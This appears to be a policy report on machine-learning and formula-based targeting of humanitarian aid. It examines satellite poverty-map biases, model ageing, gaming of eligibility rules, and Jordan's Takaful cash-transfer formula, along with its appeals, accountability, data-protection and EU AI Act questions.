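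| | Camp | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.8 | 500 | 100 |
| People scoring 0.2 | 500 | 900 |
| People in need | 500 | 260 |
| In need and reached, if everyone scoring 0.8 gets aid | 400 (80%) | 80 (31%) |

Everyone with the same score gets the same treatment, but exclusion error is 20 percent in the camp and 69 percent in the town, where most people in need have low scores. To equalise exclusion error with the same 600 places, the agency would have to move about 208 places from camp residents scoring 0.8 to town residents scoring 0.2. It would then reach 47 percent of the people in need in each place, but the total number of people in need it reached would fall from 480 to about 355.

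Treating equal scores equally reaches 125 more people in need. The objection is that poor data about a family in the town don't make that family any less hungry. These two considerations would not conflict if the scores were perfect or if both places had the same spread of scores.

Before choosing between the two aims, the agency should check that the scores are calibrated in each group. If 40 percent of the town residents scoring 0.2 were in need, their scores would be too low, and correcting them would be justified under either aim. If the scores are calibrated, the agency can visit some low-scoring town residents before giving aid. Each visit takes staff time, but a place goes only to someone in need, so narrowing the gap takes far fewer places from the camp.

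### Satellite poverty maps in cities and the countryside

Researchers usually validate machine-learning poverty maps with R², the share of the variation in survey estimates that the map explains, according to the World Bank. A map can score well on this measure simply by separating cities from the countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested how much accuracy was left within each. They trained a model for each of ten countries on three quarters of its surveyed regions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. They also simulated aid programmes for the poorest fifth of regions:

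| Where the model ranks regions | Rank correlation with measured wealth | Share of the poorest fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 | 54 to 71% |
| Urban regions only | 0.51 to 0.74 | 46 to 65% |
| Rural regions only | 0.40 to 0.82 | 38 to 73% |

An agency running a programme only in cities should therefore not rely on a map's national accuracy.

The maps also shifted aid between cities and the countryside, though the direction varied by country. Models tend to pull extreme predictions towards the average, which makes poor rural regions look richer than they are. In eight countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, rural regions received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the simulated aid than they would have if it had been allocated by measured wealth. But models also associate built-up land with wealth, so they can miss poor people in cities. This second effect seems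 to have been stronger in the Philippines and the United States, where rural regions received 2 to 3 percentage points more than they would have under measured wealth.

Aiken and colleagues tried correcting the average prediction separately for urban and rural regions, and then tried giving each its own cutoff. Separate cutoffs brought the allocation close to one based on measured wealth. Correcting the averages often helped but could make matters worse where the map was missing the urban poor. Both methods required reliable records of which regions were urban. When the researchers predicted this from the images instead, the corrections brought little or no improvement.

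These shifts are small compared with the 29 to 46 percent of the poorest regions that the national maps missed. An agency that corrects only the split between city and countryside will still send much of its aid to the wrong places within each.

Later studies have found similar biases. In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (2026), Ru, Tennant and colleagues found that models in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in richer, urban ones. Methods designed for spatial data improved overall accuracy but barely helped in the areas where the models were weakest. In Sri Lanka, the rank correlation was 0.76 among rural areas and 0.52 among urban ones. When Algama and colleagues left out one province at a time, the model identified 94 percent of the poorest quarter of areas in Western Province but only 46 percent in war-affected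 Northern Province.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the pull towards the average as:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + error, with k usually below 1

An analyst can estimate k and m from held-out survey data, then subtract m from each prediction and divide by k. This restores the scale of the predictions, but a single correction for the whole country doesn't change how the areas rank. A programme that simply selects the poorest areas will therefore choose the same ones with or without the correction.

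A guarantee about average error can also hide differences in error between groups. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) built a satellite model that explained 75 percent of the variation in wealth between African neighbourhoods, but when they applied a poverty line to its point predictions, they missed 20 percent of the neighbourhoods below the line. They reduced this to 5 percent by leaving 31 percent of all neighbourhoods unclassified, so that an agency could survey them. But the 5 percent is an average, like the coverage of a conformal interval, so the method could miss a far larger share of poor neighbourhoods in cities than in the countryside and still meet its target. The researchers suggest calibrating separately for each group but leave this to future work.

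### How models and records age

A model that passes its audit at launch will get worse as families' circumstances change. *Moving targets* found that errors in proxy means tests rise each year, and these increases add up because programmes typically update their data only every five to eight years. By then, Aiken and colleagues expect accuracy to have declined by 19 to 32 percent, which would raise the error from about 42 percent with fresh data to roughly 50 to 56 percent.

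A sudden shock can make a model fail much sooner. Housing, education and household size barely change when a crisis cuts what families can afford, so a model that relies on them will predict little change in poverty. The World Bank found that more sophisticated algorithms fail in much the same way.

A small new survey can restore much of the accuracy that area maps lose as their data age. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) compared censuses taken ten years apart in Malawi and Mozambique. The older census predicted later wealth with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. A negative value means that the old figures were less accurate than giving every place the new average. A general rise in wealth could cause this even if the ranking of places stayed the same. The paper's own model also lost accuracy over time,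 but new data from 5 percent of places restored much of it. Such a sample should include places where the model has done badly, or the update may mostly help areas where it was already accurate.

### People who change their answers or behaviour

Once people know or guess how a programme selects families, some will try to qualify. Suppose owning a television lowers a family's priority just enough to put 50 families below the cutoff. If they all hide their televisions and the number of places is fixed, 50 other families lose their aid, most likely families who answered honestly or never heard about the rule.

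Keeping the formula secret makes it harder to game, but it also makes the programme harder to challenge. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) proposes estimating how people will respond to a rule and allowing for this when fitting the model, so that the agency can publish the rule. The study tested this approach in a field experiment that gave participants an incentive to change their behaviour. In practice, the approach should mean giving less weight to features that people can easily change, such as how many calls they make, even when those features predict poverty well. Adding more poverty indicators can worsen targeting when officials are corrupt, because it makes eligibility harder to verify, according to 2013 research cited in the study.

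An agency can look for manipulation by comparing answers from before and after the rule became known, in places with and without the programme. An unusually large number of families just inside the cutoff is another warning sign. Neither sign proves cheating, since a hungry family may really have sold its television. Staff have to visit a random sample of these families before the agency removes anyone or changes the formula.

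### When aid makes a correct warning look false

Aid can prevent the crisis that a model predicted, so an agency can't evaluate a warning system just by counting how often a crisis followed a warning.

Suppose a model warns of crisis in 40 districts, but the agency has money for only 20 and chooses them by lottery. A crisis follows in 5 of the 20 districts that receive aid and in 12 of the 20 that don't. If the agency looked only at the aided districts, it would conclude that 75 percent of the warnings were false. The unaided districts suggest that about 60 percent of the warnings were correct and that aid prevented about 7 crises. This estimate is rough because there are so few districts. The difference of 35 percentage points has a margin of error of about 29 points, or more if the districts share a drought.

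A lottery is easiest to defend when the money can't cover every district with a warning and the agency has no good reason to rank one above another. Withholding available aid just to test a model would be very hard to justify. There are other useful comparisons:

- **Districts just above and just below the trigger.** If aid starts at a forecast probability of 50 percent, districts at 49 and 51 percent should be similar apart from the aid. This works only if the agency follows the trigger strictly and has enough districts close to it.
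- **Districts where aid came late for an unrelated reason.** A delayed ship is a reasonable example. A road closed by fighting is not, because the fighting also affects hunger.
- **The hazard itself.** Cash can't stop a river from rising, so the agency can check a flood forecast against the water level whether or not it sent aid. Rainfall serves the same purpose for a drought forecast, though it doesn't show whether hunger would have followed.

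Simply comparing aided with unaided districts is misleading when the agency chose the worst-off districts first. Those districts may still be worse off afterwards, which would make effective aid look useless. Comparing hunger before and after aid can also mislead, because hunger often falls after a harvest with or without aid.

If the agency measures the results with a satellite wealth map, the pull towards the average will also make the benefit look smaller than it is. With k = 0.7, aid that raised wealth by 10 points would appear to raise it by 7. The 2025 correction by Pettersson and colleagues does help here, because the size of the change matters, not just the ranking.

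### When to suspend a model

An agency should decide before launch what would make it stop using the model and what it would use instead. Otherwise staff will have to argue about both during a crisis, when the model may be the only method ready to run.

| Sign | What to use until the agency has fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| Random checks put one group's exclusion error above the agreed limit | In-person registration and visits for that group, with places reserved for it |
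| A data source stops, or a phone operator changes how it records calls | An earlier tested model that doesn't need that source, or community ranking |
| A siege, disaster or economic shock unlike anything in the training data | Aid to everyone in the worst-hit places, with smaller payments if necessary |
| Visits confirm widespread false answers near the cutoff | Visits to families near the cutoff, or community ranking |
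| Area forecasts miss new crises, or surveys keep falling outside their intervals | Analysts' judgement, based on the latest assessment and rapid surveys |

A rise in successful appeals from one group is a reason to bring the next check forward.

The limit should allow for sampling error without requiring near-certainty before anyone acts. Suppose the agency sets a limit of 50 percent exclusion error and checks 50 people in need from each group every three months. If it suspends the model only when the whole 95 percent interval is above the limit, the programme must miss at least 32 of the 50 people to trigger a suspension. When the true error is 60 percent, a single check will find that many misses only about a third of the time. The agency could instead open an investigation at 26 misses, which would catch the same problem about 90 percent of the time, and suspend the model for that group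 at 32. When the true error is an acceptable 45 percent, about one check in five will still start an investigation, but an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than months of wrongful exclusions.

Aid can continue while the model is suspended. Staff can keep paying existing recipients while they review new cases, and they should not remove anyone because of a low score alone. For Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues recommend using rankings to guide survey visits and outreach, and using recent household evidence and community consultation to inform the decisions. Pettersson and colleagues advise paying for a small, recent calibration survey in each new region and repeating it as conditions change.

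The fallback needs its own staff, money and audit of errors by group before launch. Togo's original rule of paying informal workers was simple and quick to apply, but in the later rural programme it would have identified fewer of the poorest people than a lottery.

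## Assigning responsibility and handling appeals

An audit can show that a programme misses too many families in need, but it does not get aid to any one of them. A wrongly refused family needs someone who can explain the decision, change it and make up for the lost aid. These powers often belong to different organisations, and sometimes nobody has them.

Jordan's Takaful programme, now called the Unified Cash Transfer programme, is a well-documented example. It gives cash to poor Jordanian citizens and excludes refugees, but humanitarian programmes in the country have increasingly aligned their systems with it, according to the *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) of the National Aid Fund, the state agency that runs it.

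### How Jordan ranks families

Jordan launched the Takaful aid program in 2019 with World Bank support. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). Applicants fill in a form, and the program adds records from 37 government agencies. It automatically rejects some families, such as those with a car less than five years old, and ranks the rest with a formula that uses 57 indicators.

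Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, explain the ranking. The fund estimates each household's income with a proxy means test built on a 2017–18 survey, then calculates:

X = max(estimated income, reported income) / household size

A household qualifies if X is below 119.2 dinars (about $168) per person per month, a cutoff that reflects the programme's budget. Eleven more filters then exclude some families.

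Using the higher income figure is meant to stop families from understating what they earn. But the application form also required families to report income of at least about 80 percent of their living expenses. The fund told Human Rights Watch it added this rule because many applicants had declared high expenses and no income. Together, the two rules can exclude a family for answering honestly.

Suppose a family of five earns 400 dinars a month, spends 780 and borrows the difference. The formula estimates its income at 480 dinars, or 96 per person, so it should qualify. But if it lists its true expenses, it has to report an income of at least 624 dinars, or 125 per person, and the fund rejects the family. If it understated its expenses as 500 dinars, it could report its real income and qualify. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had changed their income or expense figures to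 get the form accepted.

Some refusals follow from the rules even when all the data are right. The formula counts only Jordanian household members, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign husband or to their children with him. If a Jordanian woman, her foreign husband and their three children have an estimated income of 400 dinars, the fund divides it by one instead of five and gets 400 dinars per person instead of 80. Correcting a record would not help this family, because the rule itself would have to change.

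During 2022 the fund corrected errors in its income records and added another filter, which excluded households with an income above 100 dinars for each of the first five members plus 50 for each additional member. The limit for a family of eight was therefore 650 dinars, or about 81 per person. This excluded a family of eight with 90 dinars per person but not a family of five with the same income per person.

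The corrections mattered most near the cutoff. In the original February data, only 2.5 percent of households below the cutoff went unpaid. When Janz and Nimeh re-ranked households using September's data, being just below the cutoff raised the chance of being paid by only 36 percentage points. Some families' circumstances had changed by then, so the 36-point figure is not an error rate, but it suggests that many decisions near the cutoff depended on fragile data.

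### The replies and what has changed

Human Rights Watch concluded that Jordan should replace the formula with benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children and older people. The fund replied that only a newer car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars excluded a family on its own, and that about a quarter of recipients owned cars. It declined to publish the full list of indicators and their weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing". The World Bank defended the programme as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective.

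The two sides were partly answering different questions. The 70 interviews behind the Human Rights Watch report show how wrongful refusals can happen but not how often, because the interviewees were not a random sample. A programme can redistribute money well on average and still refuse a family because of an old car record.

The programme grew to 198,868 households in 2025, according to Zawya's *Jordan*, partly by taking in families from an older scheme. The World Bank said in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) that others recognised the programme as best practice. Janz and Nimeh published what they describe as the full model, which the fund had refused to release two years earlier. The fund was already revising the model when they published it. Jordan passed its first general data protection law in 2023, and it took effect in March 2024.

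Errors in the records may soon matter more because the government plans to make its national registry the only way to apply for five social services. One wrong entry could then affect all five. A new social registry was due by June 2026 after missing an end-of-2025 deadline, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*.

### One refusal, six organisations

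The fund might refuse a family because the registry still lists a car it has sold. Human Rights Watch heard of similar cases, including one in which a man's records still showed a car he had transferred 15 days earlier.

| Step | In Jordan | What it could explain | What it could correct | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Vehicle licensing department | What its record shows | The record, but not the refusal | No clear duty |
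| Model builder | Aid fund, with outside help | How much a car counts | Later versions of the formula | No clear duty |
| Vendor | Company that processes the data | Which data it used, if it kept them | Its own processing errors | Usually owed to the fund, if to anyone |
| Agency | Aid fund | The whole decision | The refusal | Could pay arrears |
| Government | Ministries and courts | The law and the budget | The rules, or an unlawful decision | A court might order it |
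| Donor | World Bank and others | Its funding conditions | Its own conduct and future funding | No clear duty to the family |

Even the model's builder is hard to identify. Janz and Nimeh write that the fund developed it with the World Bank and Jordan's statistics department. The World Bank's *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* credits the Jordanian government. UNICEF told Human Rights Watch that it gave technical advice, and WFP said it had no active role in the algorithm but had helped with payments, home visits and complaints. These accounts may all be accurate, but a family could not tell from them whom to ask about the car.

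The vendor may be unable to explain an old decision. The company data that Janz and Nimeh used lacked some of the model's indicators. The system stored the final income estimate but not all the inputs behind it. Janz and Nimeh recommend keeping the raw data from every run and recording whether each item came from the registry or the family.

Staff visit households that the fund has deemed eligible and verify their data, but often do not visit those that are far from qualifying. They can therefore catch errors in a family's favour, but errors that wrongly exclude a family may remain until it appeals.

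Early Warning System's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project* explains that people harmed by a project the World Bank finances can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. The panel examines whether the Bank followed its own policies. It cannot put a family back on the payment list, so the family depends on the fund's own appeals process.

### What happens to an appeal

The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and early October 2022. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75 percent of applicants did not know they could complain about registration. One woman interviewed by Human Rights Watch appealed online, and the fund upheld its decision without telling her why.

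The National Aid Fund reports that it received about 352,000 cases, including simple questions, between November 2020 and September 2024 and resolved more than 98 percent. That rate measures how many cases staff closed, not how many refusals they reversed or whether their decisions were correct. In a survey described in the same plan, 73 percent of respondents had never used the complaints system, and 60 percent of those did not know about it or how to use it.

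Under the published procedure, appeals go to the eligibility department in the directorate that runs the programme. Staff look up the applicant's national ID and application to find the reason for the refusal. The procedure sets no deadline for resolving the case and does not mention back pay.

Jordanian firms that applied for pandemic wage subsidies had a stronger appeals process. A committee that included outside members studied each objection, and a higher committee reviewed its decision. Rejected firms received reasons and could object again. Some firms that had waited too long early in the pandemic received support retroactively. The same World Bank project financed both schemes, so a better process was feasible, although there were far fewer firms than families.

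### Courts, data protection and the EU AI Act

A family refused aid by a UN agency usually cannot sue. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN, including agencies such as UNHCR and WFP, is immune from legal process unless it waives immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide another way to settle private-law disputes, but the UN has interpreted this duty narrowly. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' compensation claims, and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld its immunity. A family's claim over a refused ration would probably fail too.

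NGOs generally have no such immunity. A family could in theory sue an NGO where the NGO is registered or where it works, but the family would have to show a legal right to aid that the NGO may have given as charity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has immunities under its agreements with individual states.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations established in the EU even when they process data about people elsewhere. A French NGO that scores refugees in Jordan from its Paris office must follow it, but Jordan's aid fund does not have to. People can ask to see and correct their data and can claim compensation for harm from a violation. The regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are made solely by a computer. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can ask for human review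 and contest the result.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An NGO therefore cannot assume that having an employee approve every score avoids the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. The GDPR does not override the UN's immunity, but it can bind a European company that processes data for a UN agency.

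The EU AI Act covers only part of this field. It classes an AI system as high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. The rules for these systems require records and human oversight, and give people a right to an explanation. They mainly apply when the system is supplied in the EU, its user is based there, or its results are used there.

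| Who decides on aid | Does the AI Act's high-risk category apply? |
|---|---|
| Jordan's aid fund, in Jordan | No, unless the results are used in the EU |
| A UN agency, outside the EU | Usually not, and immunity would block enforcement |
| An EU-based NGO running a public benefit for an authority | Possibly |
| An EU-based NGO giving out its own donations abroad | Probably not, because this is not a public benefit |

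The EU AI Act explicitly exempts international organisations only for law-enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU, so their aid work has no blanket exemption. A formula is not an AI system under the Act if staff set every weight by hand, but it may be if the weights are learned from survey data. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so agencies need to check which date applies.

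### Rules that bind staff and rules that only advise

Aid organisations have many internal rules, some of them binding within the organisation, but these rarely give a family refused aid anything it can enforce from outside.

| Rule | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UN data protection principles (2018) and AI principles (2022) | Transparency, accuracy, human oversight and accountability | A shared framework that UN bodies apply through their own policies |
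| UNHCR's data protection policy (2022) | Access to personal data, correction and a way to object | Binding on UNHCR staff |
| OCHA's Data Responsibility Guidelines | Safe, ethical and effective handling of data | Internal rules for OCHA |
| Inter-agency guidance on data responsibility (2023) | Shared procedures for a whole humanitarian response | Advice to other organisations |
| ICRC data protection rules and AI policy | Rights over personal data, and precaution in using AI | Internal rules, with an independent data protection commission |
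| Core Humanitarian Standard (2024) | A safe way to complain and get a response | Voluntary, unless an organisation commits to it or a donor requires it |

A donor can make any of these rules binding on an NGO by writing them into a grant agreement. The NGO then owes the duty to the donor, who may never hear about the family. The most useful grant condition would therefore require an appeals process that families can use directly.

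Vinck and Pham (2026) of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative argue in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that ethical principles give weak protection when the people affected have little power. They call for enforceable duties on how long organisations keep data, who can see them and what happens after harm occurs. They also argue that no system should determine access to aid unless people can appeal and someone has clear authority to reverse the result. Their article is a short commentary and does not test these safeguards, but Jordan's experience supports their argument about appeals.

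### AI use without policies, and AI that arrives in updates

Many organisations have not written even basic rules for using AI. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a January survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that 75 percent of respondents used AI daily or weekly, but only 23 percent said their organisation had a formal AI policy, up one percentage point from 2025. The figure was 39 percent in UN agencies and 13 percent in local organisations, whose staff were the most frequent daily users.

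More than 80 percent of respondents came from the Global South, so the survey reflects more than the views of Western headquarters. But people chose whether to take part, and several may work for the same organisation, so the 23 percent of respondents is not a reliable estimate of the share of all aid organisations with these policies. It also does not show whether the policies cover appeals.

A policy for buying AI would miss systems that an organisation never knowingly buys. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital-rights group Access Now, found from 70 interviews and two workshops that AI often enters aid organisations through updates to software they already use. Purchasing departments compare prices and features once, but the supplier can change the product later.

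Coppi describes a chatbot that began as a prototype for displaced young people in Lebanon. Its developer later supplied a US eating-disorder charity with a version called Tessa, which gave fixed answers. The developer then added generative AI, and Tessa started giving potentially harmful advice. The developer said the contract allowed the upgrade, while the charity said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. It remains unclear who was responsible.

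A contract can prevent much of this. It can require the supplier to announce any change that might alter decisions, let the agency test and refuse the change, and keep the old version running in the meantime. It should also give the agency the records it needs to explain each result. Coppi considers it safest for organisations to develop their own systems, using open-source software and trusted suppliers, but acknowledges that most cannot afford to. Small NGOs might get better terms by negotiating together.

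### Consent when a family needs the aid

The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that applicants in Jordan consent before the fund looks up their records. But the fund cannot assess an application without those records, so a family that refuses gets nothing. Vinck and Pham say consent has the same problem in humanitarian work generally, and that people often cannot foresee how others will use or combine their data.

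A useful test of consent is whether the family would receive the same aid if it refused to share its data. If not, the agency should explain that it needs the data, collect as little as possible and rely on a legal basis other than consent where the law allows. It should not use a signature as evidence that the family accepted the risks. Families can still give real consent to extra uses, such as sharing data with researchers, and to the use of phone records if those who refuse can have a home visit instead without losing priority.

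### What to disclose and what families might exploit

Although the formula was secret, people in Jordan tried to influence its results. Many suspected that owning a car counted against them. In the village of Burbaita, a community activist told Human Rights Watch that six or seven of his neighbours' cars were registered in his name. The neighbours still needed the cars to fetch water and food.

The programme may also have discouraged families from buying cars. In one analysis by Janz and Nimeh, car ownership rose by 12 percentage points among families without the payments and fell by 1 point among similar families that received them. Recipients may have avoided cars to stay eligible, or may have been unable to afford them. The effect disappeared in one of the study's other tests.

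An agency can disclose a lot without making cheating much easier. It should publish the automatic exclusions, since families cannot appeal rules they don't know about, and show each family the data it used and the main facts that counted against them. If there is evidence of gaming, it could keep the exact weights from the public but give them to an independent auditor. In a 2025 ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

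### Testing whether human review works

Vinck and Pham say reviewers need authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits and the local context, access to its inputs and outputs, and a route for appeals. Reviewers also need time. Ten people working full time on Jordan's 100,000 appeals in 2022 would have had about nine minutes for each. The fund's call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, which leaves less than five minutes per call.

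Giving reviewers more time will not help if they see only the data that caused the error. If the registry wrongly lists a family as owning a car, checking it again will confirm the refusal. Reviewers need to be able to call the family, accept a bill of sale or send someone to visit. Visits need rules because staff can judge families by their own ideas of what poverty looks like. One couple told Human Rights Watch that an interviewer on a video visit had asked to see "something messy".

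The share of refusals that reviewers reverse does not show whether the review works. A rate of 2 percent could mean that the model makes few wrong refusals or that reviewers rarely question its decisions. To test the review, an agency can take 50 past refusals that a full investigation found to be wrong and 50 that it confirmed, remove the outcomes, and mix the cases into the normal workload. If reviewers correct only 15 of the 50 wrong refusals, the review misses 70 percent of the errors. The agency can then repeat the test with other cases, giving reviewers more time or letting them call the families. If they now correct 40, the agency has reason to fund that change.

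Language models could help sort complaints, but they may miss some of the most serious ones. In their ongoing evaluation, Vinck and Pham find that such models identify plainly stated needs such as hunger reasonably well, but do less well when fear, stigma or discrimination shapes what people say. Staff who know the context should therefore read any complaint that might involve safety, and a sample of those the model marks as routine.

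### An appeal that arrives in time

The agency should name one person to be responsible for the decision, with the power to reverse a refusal and suspend the model. If several organisations run a programme together, they should choose this person before launch and tell families how to reach that person's office. Each case record should include the data and their dates, the model version, the score, the cutoff, and any changes staff made and why.

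Families in Jordan who missed out received a message that they were "not among the poorest". A more useful notice might read:

> We did not select your family this time. Our records show that five people live in your home and that you own a pickup truck. If this is wrong, you can call this free number or visit the office below by 14 March. Someone who did not make the first decision will answer you within 14 days.

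The agency should also offer the notice by voice and in local languages, and accept appeals in person. Its deadline for answering an appeal should depend on how long a family can manage without the aid, so 14 days might be acceptable for a monthly payment but not for an emergency food ration. If the agency plans to stop a family's existing aid, it should keep providing it until it decides the appeal.

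A programme also needs to set aside money for successful appeals. If it has 1,000 places and expects 200 appeals, of which about 15 percent usually succeed, it should hold back roughly 30 places. Otherwise, a family that wins has to wait or take another family's place. The reserve can also pay for temporary aid in urgent cases. If a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment, the earlier cutoff rule supports such aid even when the appeal will probably fail.

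The agency should also pay arrears to families it wrongly refused. Under Jordan's payment scale, a family of five receives 100 dinars a month, so a six-month wrongful refusal costs the family 600 dinars. Back pay may clear the family's debts, but it cannot make up for missed meals.

Once staff have confirmed the error, they should correct the record at its source, or the next monthly update may list the car again. They should also look for other families refused because of the same outdated vehicle data and review their cases without waiting for appeals.
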